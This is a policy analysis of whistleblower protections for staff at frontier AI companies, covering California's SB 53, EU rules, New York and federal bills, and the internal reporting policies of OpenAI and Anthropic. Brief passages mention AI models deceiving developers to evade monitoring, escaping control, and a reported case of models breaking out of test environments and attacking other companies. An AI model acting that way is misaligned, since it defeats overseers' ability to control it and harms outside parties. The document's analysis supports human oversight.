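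Legislators must first decide whom to protect. Most existing laws for private companies cover all employees, so the main question is whether to add contractors and other outsiders. Wider coverage could hold companies to account more effectively, but it might require them to set up more reporting channels and legal arrangements. Legislators must also decide which concerns to protect. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that protection could extend beyond violations of the law, using the "good faith" reporting standard from cybersecurity. Finally, legislators must decide who should receive reports. A clear procedure can help expose problems while protecting trade secrets and information that could compromise security.

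Including contractors seems to add only a modest burden for a company that already runs a reporting channel. The benefit could be large because contractors may be the first to see a dangerous result. LawAI notes that frontier companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave).

The Hamburg experiment provides a better argument for narrow coverage. Employees who expected to be dismissed sent false reports once any report protected them, and a contractor whose contract is about to end could have the same incentive. But a law can exclude deliberately false reports by protecting only staff who reasonably believe what they report. LawAI also sees an advantage in protecting only staff who work on the risks, since their reports are likely to be better informed.

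The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to the new bill to satisfy its opponents. They narrowed its coverage by removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and limiting some categories of "critical safety incident" to those that actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum fine for breaking the law's safety rules from $10 million to $1 million.

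### What California's law covers

Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, have additional duties.

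Staff may find it hard to tell whether the Act applies to their employer. CalMatters (2025) names Google and OpenAI as examples of companies whose employees gain protection. In January 2026, however, LawAI found only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. The list has probably grown as companies have trained bigger models.

The Act most strongly protects *covered employees*, who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes harm, and loss of control over a model that injures somebody. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

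LawAI points out that this definition could be read very broadly or very narrowly. Everyone in information security arguably helps to address the risk of stolen weights, so a large share of a company's staff could qualify. A court might instead limit the term to the safety team, or to part of it. Until a court decides, many employees will have to guess whether they are covered before they report a concern.

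A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a *catastrophic risk*. To count as catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable and meet three conditions:

- The developer's work could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
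- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

These conditions leave out some very serious dangers. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not count, however large. LawAI adds that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate events at different times and still not meet the single-incident condition. But the whistleblower rules are broader than the rest of the Act in one respect. They refer to "foundation models" of any size, so they can cover a danger from a frontier developer's smaller models.

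Critics disagree about how much an employee needs to know. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) argues that the Act departs from standard whistleblower law by requiring whistleblowers to show more than a good-faith belief. LawAI considers the Act's standard, "reasonable cause to believe", favourable to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law. LawAI's reading fits the text better, because an employee does not have to prove the danger. But Luskin is right that the threshold is a problem, because an employee with good reason to worry may have no good way to estimate whether a new kind of failure would hurt 20 people or 2,000.

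The Act protects covered employees who raise concerns in ordinary conversation as well as in formal reports. They can tell their manager, the Attorney General, a federal authority, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Unlike people seeking protection under Dodd-Frank, they do not have to fill in a form or contact a regulator first. The Act does not protect a conversation with a teammate who has no authority over the problem, although people often discuss a concern with a colleague before taking it to a manager.

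An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to do so. The state's own penalty is much weaker. LawAI puts it at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million.

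### Two employees with the same worry

Suppose a safety evaluator and a billing engineer at a large frontier developer both see a test result showing that an unreleased model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill hundreds of people. The company has followed its published safety framework and plans to release the model, so neither employee thinks the company has broken the law. Each tells their own manager, and the company fires both for it.

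The evaluator is a covered employee and can sue under SB 53. The engineer is almost certainly not a covered employee, and the general statute does not protect them because they did not report a violation. The engineer may still have a claim under California's common law, which Luskin notes can protect people whose dismissal goes against public policy.

Suppose the framework had promised a second test before release and the company skipped it. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the company would have broken state law. The general statute would then protect the engineer too, if they reported the skipped test. The table shows whether either statute would protect a report to a manager.

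| Concern | Covered employee | Other employee |
|---|---|---|
| A lawful release that could contribute to a catastrophe | Yes | No |
| A skipped test that the published framework had promised | Yes | Yes |
| A lawful release that could kill or seriously injure 20 people | No | No |
| An odd test result that nobody can yet explain | Probably not | No |

The second row may be the Act's most important help to staff who want to raise concerns, because it gives every employee of a large developer the protection that was missing in the California Report's example. Employees can also report a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or a failure to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. According to LawAI, this is the first time employees have been protected for correcting a company's public statements about its safety framework, though the protection covers only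 reports to the authorities or to someone inside the company.

However, much of this protection depends on what the company chose to promise. The vaguer its framework, the fewer possible breaches staff can report. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law also gives the engineer a reason to describe a worry about the model as a breach of the framework. Staff in the three teaching hospitals collected evidence before they raised a concern, and AI staff might similarly look for a broken rule before they report. That would make some reports clearer and delay others.

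### The anonymous channel and the Attorney General

Large developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of the Act. The company must send the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and what the company has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report.

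These duties address the belief that reporting is futile more directly than a ban on retaliation does. Monthly updates keep a report from being silently dropped, though they can't guarantee action, and the quarterly reports make it harder for a manager to hide a problem from the board.

LawAI warns that companies can probably identify who sent many of the anonymous reports, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel, and the Act does not explicitly forbid them to try. Opening the channel to everyone would make senders harder to identify. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy does not restrict who can use its anonymous channel for these concerns.

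An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports a sincere but vague concern may therefore have used the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

Employees covered by SB 53 can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the Assembly Committee's summary of existing law. LawAI's criticism that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirements therefore seems too strong for the hotline. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

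A bigger weakness of SB 53 is that it lets the safety evaluator report a danger that breaks no law, but doesn't give the state a clear way to stop it. The Attorney General can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. But LawAI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene when a company has broken no law, and no federal authority with established jurisdiction over these risks.

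### What a high threshold may teach staff

Frontier developers must inform covered employees of their rights, either through a notice displayed at work or in writing at least once a year. For some staff, this notice may be the most concrete description they see of what counts as a serious AI risk. An employee who reads about 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage could reasonably conclude that the company does not want reports of smaller risks.

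LawAI and Luskin both worry that the threshold will discourage staff from reporting. LawAI notes that the wording seems to treat a risk of 49 deaths as too minor to report to the government, whereas New York's general law can cover significant harm to one person. Neither has data on how AI staff behave.

SB 53 does not remove any existing protection. Before 2026, the general statute did not protect a Californian who warned of a lawful danger to 20 people, so the Act could discourage reporting only through the impression it gives. That is plausible, because many employees already believe they need solid data before they speak up. But most people probably don't check a statute before they mention an odd result to a manager. The threshold seems more likely to matter later, when the manager has dismissed the concern and the employee is deciding whether to persist.

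Companies could easily reduce the risk by saying in the same notice that they also want to hear about smaller and less certain problems. To find out whether the threshold discourages people from reporting, researchers could describe dangers of different sizes to staff before and after they receive the notice, and ask which ones they would raise and with whom. A change in their answers about the smaller dangers would show that the notice had changed their idea of what is worth reporting.

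### The European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They can also report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to, or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it.

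The Directive protects far more people than SB 53. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report. A contractor who finds a dangerous flaw while red-teaming could be protected under the Directive but not under SB 53. Protection for relatives could matter in AI because spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in the industry, according to LawAI.

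Under the European rules, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person follow it up, and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. If the company takes spoken reports, the reporter can also ask for a meeting in person, which probably suits a vague worry better than a form does. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates but does not explicitly require an impartial investigator.

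The Directive may protect informal reports less well than SB 53 does. It covers people who report through the internal procedures it describes, go to a public authority or, in some circumstances, go public. SB 53 clearly protects a covered employee who only tells their manager, but it is less certain that a passing remark to a manager would count as an internal report under the Directive's wording. A cautious employee in Europe therefore has some reason to start with the formal channel.

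Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) reports the Commission as saying that protection from retaliation would begin on 2 August 2026. Before then, staff could rely on the Directive only if an AI problem also broke another law it covered. In their guide to the two laws, Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a general-purpose model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity. They also warn that some countries might be slow to bring their national laws into line.

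The main gap is in coverage of what companies do before they release a model. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, according to the text kept by AGORA. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model. SB 53 covers more, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes the development, storage and use of models as well as their release. An engineer who thinks an unreleased model is deceiving its developers might therefore be better protected in California than in Europe, if they are a covered employee.

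### The AI Office's reporting tool

People can also report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can report in any EU language, follow their report's progress and answer questions, all without revealing who they are. This could make it easier to follow up on anonymous reports than it is with ordinary company hotlines, if reporters log back in more often.

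According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three staff members receive all reports made through the EU AI Office's channel, and they need the reporter's consent to share identifying details with anyone else. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven days and give results within three to six months. AIWI, which had limited input into the channel's policies, calls it the first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI professionals. One insider at a frontier company told AIWI that such a channel would help make whistleblowing "a routine and anticipated practice".

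The tool accepts a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. Staff can use it to report possible breaches of the AI Act and any other activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. However, someone who reports a danger that breaches no EU law may have no protection if their employer finds out. Staff in the United States can also use the tool, but they do not get the EU's protection against retaliation.

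The AI Office has rules to enforce when a report reveals a breach of the AI Act, whereas California's Attorney General has none to enforce when the reported danger is lawful. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### New York and Congress

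Like SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The governor signed amendments to the act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. According to the law firm Davis Polk, one notable difference from SB 53 is that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

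New York's general law already protects reports of dangers that break no law, so that omission matters less than it seems. The billing engineer from the earlier example would have a better case in New York than in California if they reasonably believed that the release posed a substantial and specific danger to the public. New York's law applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job, and it also protects people who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity. However, staff in New York have no right to an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates.

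The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025, would cover many more people. According to Luskin, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a possible AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith. They would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law, and the risk they reported would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The bill would also void agreements that force whistleblowers into private arbitration. Congress had not enacted it by late January 2026, when AIWI reviewed the protections available to AI staff.

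Of these laws, the federal bill would probably help people with early concerns the most, because they would not have to estimate casualties or work out whether they were responsible for the risk. It might still not cover a vague worry about pressure to finish a test quickly if the employee could not connect it to a vulnerability or violation.

Federal law could also weaken California's protections. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. If Congress overrode the whole Act without replacing it, the safety evaluator would lose their protection for reporting dangers that break no law. The billing engineer would lose some protection too, because skipping a test promised in a framework might no longer violate state law.

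### Figures on use

Neither California nor the EU had published figures on the use of these channels by early December 2026. The Commission's page on its tool does not give the number of reports received. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce an annual anonymised report on the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed.

Those figures will leave out reports that staff made only inside their companies, and SB 53 does not require companies to publish their internal totals. The quarterly reports to directors will give each company more information about what reaches its anonymous channel, but they won't include concerns that staff raise with their managers or keep to themselves.

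## OpenAI: exit agreements and the Raising Concerns Policy

California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to run an internal channel for anonymous reports but leaves most of the design to the company. OpenAI's policy on staff concerns is public, so outsiders can see which concerns lead to an investigation. OpenAI first published the policy in October 2024, five months after the public learned how the company had kept former employees from criticising it.

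### Vested equity and silence after leaving

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years and announced his resignation in April 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. In May he wrote online that the equity he gave up by refusing was about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

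On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox. According to the passage Willison quotes, it forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Some had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo. More than 500 people may have signed, according to an online post that AIWI cites.

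The secrecy clause helps explain why nobody outside OpenAI had heard of these terms, which the company had apparently used since 2017. It probably also kept many employees from learning about the terms before they resigned. If so, the terms can't have done much to stop those employees from raising concerns with a manager. They mainly silenced former employees, who would otherwise have had less to fear from the company than current staff. If the terms damaged trust inside OpenAI, they more likely did so after the Vox article, when staff could read how the company had treated their former colleagues, but nobody seems to have measured this.

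Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. In the statement quoted by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained company documents containing such provisions, some of which Altman had reportedly signed, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. It matters little that OpenAI never carried out the threat, because the threat could still persuade people to sign.

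In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI. They complained that its agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports. Five US senators wrote to Altman about the agreements. The SEC has not announced any action.

### The Right to Warn letter

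On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from telling the public about serious risks. All four signatories still at OpenAI withheld their names, while Neel Nanda, the only one still at Google DeepMind, gave his. Five people are too few to compare the companies, but the four at OpenAI evidently saw some risk in being named.

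The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism;
- to create an anonymous process for reporting risks;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the charges thin and suggested that the signatories' agreements with their employers might be the reason. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, and pointed to its Integrity Line hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. The hotline only partly met the signatories' request for an anonymous process, because it delivers reports to OpenAI and they wanted reports to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

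### Two accounts of a dismissal

OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in the spring of 2024. He had written an internal memo warning that the company's security was too weak to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and shared it with board members.

By his account, OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had sent three outside researchers a safety planning document for comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such drafts was normal. He also said he was told the security memo was the reason for "a firing and not a warning", and that OpenAI had questioned him about his team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal, and it disputes his description of its security.

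In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that if these statements are true, OpenAI probably retaliated against a whistleblower. That conclusion depends on a private conversation that only one side has described. Even if the employee did break a confidentiality rule, the memo could have made the penalty harsher. A ban on retaliation therefore has to cover the severity of a punishment as well as the official reason for it.

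### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreements. It also released former employees from the clause, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Only five people had publicly confirmed their release when AIWI wrote its case study, but the others may have had no reason to announce it.

OpenAI did not accept the letter's request about confidential information. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it acknowledged that some confidentiality clauses could limit what staff tell the public, with exceptions for reports made internally or to regulators. OpenAI (2026) still bars current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

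The policy OpenAI published in October 2024 was three pages long. In it, the company promised to investigate alleged misconduct, but referred concerns about "business or policy decisions", including product launches, to the teams responsible for those decisions. It set no deadlines, and staff who gave their names might get feedback "on a case-by-case basis". The company replaced it in January 2026 with a 13-page version, which still separates misconduct from disagreements about decisions but gives AI safety its own procedure.

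### Misconduct reports and AI safety concerns

OpenAI defines *misconduct* as conduct that breaks a law or company policy, or that endangers health and safety at work. An *AI safety concern* is any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers, other people or society.

After a check for conflicts of interest, a misconduct report goes to an investigation team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with human resources and others, and reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline.

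According to the policy, AI safety concerns are "often best raised and discussed through normal business channels" because assessing them requires a lot of context. Staff can still take a concern to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance reviews it with subject experts to establish whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. The reviewers can conclude that this is the case, or pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation".

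| | Misconduct report | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the reviewers | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide with sufficient information? |
| Acknowledgement | Target of two business days | No deadline |
| News for the reporter | Update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice when the review ends, with no deadline |
| Possible result | A finding, and discipline if justified | No further action, or escalation |
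| Later check on the reporter | Possible after 30–45 days, for complaints such as retaliation or harassment | None mentioned |
| Appeal | None mentioned | None mentioned |

AI safety concerns and misconduct overlap in the Raising Concerns Policy. The policy lists failing to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, as an example of an AI safety concern, but it treats an *intentional* violation of a company policy on safe testing as misconduct. An employee who sees that a colleague has skipped a test usually can't tell whether the colleague meant to break a rule, misunderstood it or had permission.

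### One rushed evaluation, two routes

Suppose an engineer is helping to test whether an unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks. The team planned ten days of testing, but its leader stops after three to protect the launch date and tells senior staff that the evaluation is complete. The engineer suspects that more attempts would have revealed a dangerous ability, but can't prove it because nobody made them.

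The engineer first raises this in a launch meeting, as OpenAI prefers. The leader might agree to add a sentence about the shortened test to the summary, which would take five minutes and wouldn't require accusing anyone. If the leader says the launch date is fixed, the engineer can escalate it as an AI safety concern, as misconduct, or as both.

If the engineer reports the cut from ten days of testing to three as an AI safety concern, Compliance and its experts ask who approved the launch and what they knew. If the approvers thought the test had lasted ten days, they lacked sufficient information, and the review should give it to them. They might then order the other seven days of testing. If they knew about the cut and accepted it, the reviewers can close the matter. The engineer learns that the review is over, but may never learn whether anyone thought three days was enough.

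If the engineer files a misconduct report, an investigator asks whether the leader broke a rule. If the ten days were only a plan, there may be no violation, and the investigator can clear the leader without assessing the model. If the published framework had promised ten days, cutting the test could also breach SB 53, and OpenAI counts any violation of law as misconduct, whatever the leader intended. The engineer would get a finding, but would also have put a colleague under investigation.

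The policy does not commit OpenAI to delaying the launch during the review in either case. A 30-day deadline is not much help if the model launches within a week. Short evaluations are also a realistic worry, because AIWI lists anonymous disclosures from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days.

In 2026 or shortly before, two OpenAI employees sent top executives a similar warning, emailing them that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), carrying New York Times reporting. The employees said no new security measures followed. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked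 the AI company Hugging Face and others.

The article doesn't mention whether either employee went to Compliance. If they had, the reviewers might have found that the right people already knew about the problem and had made a decision. The reviewers could still have sent the matter to the board committee, or judged that the executives didn't know enough about the risk. But reviewers who look at who made a decision, and on what information, can approve a bad decision made by well-informed people.

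### What the design gets right and wrong

OpenAI keeps safety concerns out of formal investigations, which spares staff the burden of proof that kept people quiet in the three teaching hospitals. Staff need only a reasonable belief that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed". They don't have to show that the model is dangerous or that anyone did wrong. By contrast, OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague.

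The safety review is also well suited to finding information that failed to reach senior decision-makers, as happened with the engineers' objections the night before the Challenger launch. It would be much less useful against a risk that everyone has come to accept, such as the damaged seals in the years before the launch. Questioning such a risk requires re-examining the evidence, which OpenAI does not promise to do.

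Some of the policy's wording could discourage staff from escalating a concern. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to "pause and reflect" on whether it involved good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, and adds that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. This is fair advice in a research company, where people often disagree. But a junior engineer often can't see what senior staff debated, and may assume their decision was sound when those senior staff lacked a crucial fact.

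A conversation with a manager may also be less informal than it looks, because OpenAI expects managers to "promptly escalate issues through the appropriate reporting pathways". This should keep managers from burying warnings, but an employee who only wanted a second opinion on an odd result could find that the manager has reported it to Compliance. The policy does not specify how serious a remark has to be before a manager must pass it on, or whether the employee has any say.

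The lack of a finding is probably the biggest weakness, because telling staff only that a review has ended will do little to persuade them that speaking up makes a difference. OpenAI could send the reporter a short explanation of who made the decision, what information they had and why they accepted the risk. It could do this without investigating anyone, though it might sometimes have to leave out confidential details.

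Protection from retaliation applies to both kinds of concern and covers subtle treatment such as isolating someone. If the engineer is punished for raising a safety concern, they can report the punishment as misconduct and get an investigation. However, OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Managers need to be able to criticise poor work, but a bad performance review is also an easy way to punish someone. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one respondent to an anonymous survey of AI insiders who expected "subtle, indirect consequences", rather than dismissal, for using official channels. AIWI gives no figures on how common this view was.

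OpenAI has also changed its promise of anonymity. The 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. In the 2026 version, OpenAI replaced that sentence with a statement that it can't access the technical data that would identify the person. A technical barrier may be more reliable than a rule, though a report's contents can still reveal who wrote it. AIWI also lists a disclosure from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages, to trace press leaks. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has used the tool on hotline reports, but its use on leaks could make staff less confident that they would stay anonymous.

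Staff can go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI first. The general policy does not extend this protection to disclosures to journalists or outside safety researchers, although the EU appendix recognises limited legal rights to go public. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI chose "Full" when asked about protection for disclosures to groups such as regulators, journalists and civil society, but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. The dispute over three dismissals in 2026 suggests that an employee who relied on the survey answer could seriously misjudge the risk of talking to an outside researcher.

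### AIWI's assessment

AIWI and a group of outside experts reviewed the 2024 version of the policy and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. On 27 January 2026, AIWI published a preliminary assessment of the new version. It found that the new policy wholly or partly met eight of the recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical, and called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. OpenAI said it had already been revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so it is uncertain how much AIWI influenced the changes.

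AIWI welcomed the central role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety and the new deadlines. But OpenAI sets out those deadlines only in the procedure for misconduct. An employee with a safety concern may still have a right to monthly updates under SB 53, though AIWI notes that the policy doesn't mention them.

The assessment also found several gaps:

- **Independence.** The policy does not show how far Compliance is independent of the lawyers, human resources and executives. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its investigators could examine senior managers and hire outside experts without approval, but the published policy contains no such guarantee.
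- **Appeals.** An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated way to appeal or to take the concern directly to the board's safety committee.
- **Enforceability.** It is unclear whether an employee could hold OpenAI to its promises in court where they go beyond existing law.
- **Results.** OpenAI does not commit to measuring how well the system works or reporting on its use to staff, the board or the public.

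AIWI warned that these problems might lead well-informed insiders to avoid the channel, especially for concerns about senior leaders or catastrophic risks. The warning is based on the policy's text, not on evidence of how staff behave, and AIWI campaigns for stronger protection and refers insiders to lawyers. But its criticisms are easy to check against the policy, and most hold up. Its praise also covers only what OpenAI has written down. In October 2026, after the dismissals, AIWI's leader Koch (2026) and two co-authors argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's actions "keep contradicting its words".

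Published results would help settle whether the system works. AIWI suggests publishing figures on reports received and resolved, complaints of retaliation, reporters' satisfaction and the share of reporters who later left the company. It compared six AI companies and found that none published such results. Some companies in other industries do, and AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. For OpenAI, the most useful additions to AIWI's list would be how many safety concerns Compliance closed without escalating them and how often an escalation changed a decision.

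### Changes later in 2026

Neither a newer version of the policy nor the fuller evaluation that AIWI promised in January seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That may make it harder for an engineer to know whom to approach about a rushed evaluation, and for Compliance to identify the right decision-makers.

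Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published the same day, covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. This could give an engineer with an odd test result a way to have the model investigated without accusing a colleague, which the January policy does not provide. It would be less suited to a concern that managers are rushing a test, because the model may not have behaved in unintended ways yet.

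## Anthropic: a channel for breaches of its safety policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a channel for reporting that the company has broken its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The channel covers a much narrower subject than OpenAI's policy, so it is clearer what the recipient of a report has to decide. But it offers little to an employee who thinks Anthropic is following the RSP but the RSP isn't good enough.

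### How the policy became public

In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to a process for staff to anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. The company kept the detailed reporting rules internal.

In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign, Publish Your Policies, to get AI companies to release their whistleblowing rules. More than 35 people signed up, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. They wanted outsiders to be able to check whether the channels were safe to use. AIWI also argues that publication helps staff, many of whom don't learn that their company has a system until it is too late. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asked companies with private policies why they hadn't published them. Anthropic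 pointed to its transparency page and said it expected to share more soon.

Anthropic published the policy that December. AIWI called it the first major AI company to do this without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That is a little generous, since California's SB 53 was about to require an anonymous channel for certain staff, though not a public policy. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published only fragments or nothing. They had made little progress by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a full policy that the public could read.

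### Who reads a report

Under the December 2025 version, staff report anonymously through a platform run by the hotline vendor NAVEX. AIWI interprets the policy as also allowing reports from research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models, though it could not establish exactly which outsiders qualify.

In an online discussion, an employee described how an early version of the system keeps reports anonymous. Anyone with the link can open the platform, so people can report from their own computer or after leaving the company. They write down the concern, attach any documents, and get a random password that lets them log back in to add details and exchange messages with whoever is handling the report. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for two-way anonymous contact, and gave Google, OpenAI and Meta zero. This contact works only if people log back in,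 which most anonymous users of ordinary company hotlines don't. The platform also can't hide someone's identity if only two people could have known about the breach.

Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. Kaplan understood the technical questions and had the authority to fix a problem. But the officer is also responsible for making sure Anthropic follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a report that somebody skipped a required safeguard is partly a report about the officer's own work. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 5 out of 10 on whether reports go to an impartial recipient.

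If a report concerns the officer's own behaviour, it goes to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, instead. She sits on the board and is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. That could work well for a complaint about Kaplan, but much less well for one about the chief executive. People in the online discussion raised this problem about the early version, which had the same fallback. The employee would have been comfortable going to either sibling, but offered to suggest adding another board member.

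Anthropic's 2026 version of the policy names more recipients, but the Future of Life Institute gave a version dated 24 March 2026 zero on whether it provides a separate route for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to a board committee. OpenAI and Google got full marks on this measure. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an unusual body whose members have no financial stake in the company, could hear such complaints. It has the power to appoint a majority of the board over time.

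SB 53 requires quarterly reports to directors on catastrophic dangers and violations of the Act, so a staff complaint that Anthropic broke some other promise in the RSP is not guaranteed to reach the board. Anthropic says the board and the Trust also receive its risk reports, which come out every three to six months, but these assess the dangers of its models and don't summarize staff complaints.

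### When a conversation is not a report

Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. Staff can now report by email as well as through the platform, and to people other than the officer. They can also discuss a concern informally before deciding what to do. An informal conversation does not count as a "report", and it does not trigger an investigation unless the employee then files a report.

Suppose an engineer notices that a monitoring tool was switched off for a weekend and thinks the RSP required it to be running, but doesn't know whether somebody approved an exception. Under the new rule, the engineer can ask, and may quickly learn that a second tool was doing the same job, without anyone having opened an investigation into the colleague who switched the first one off.

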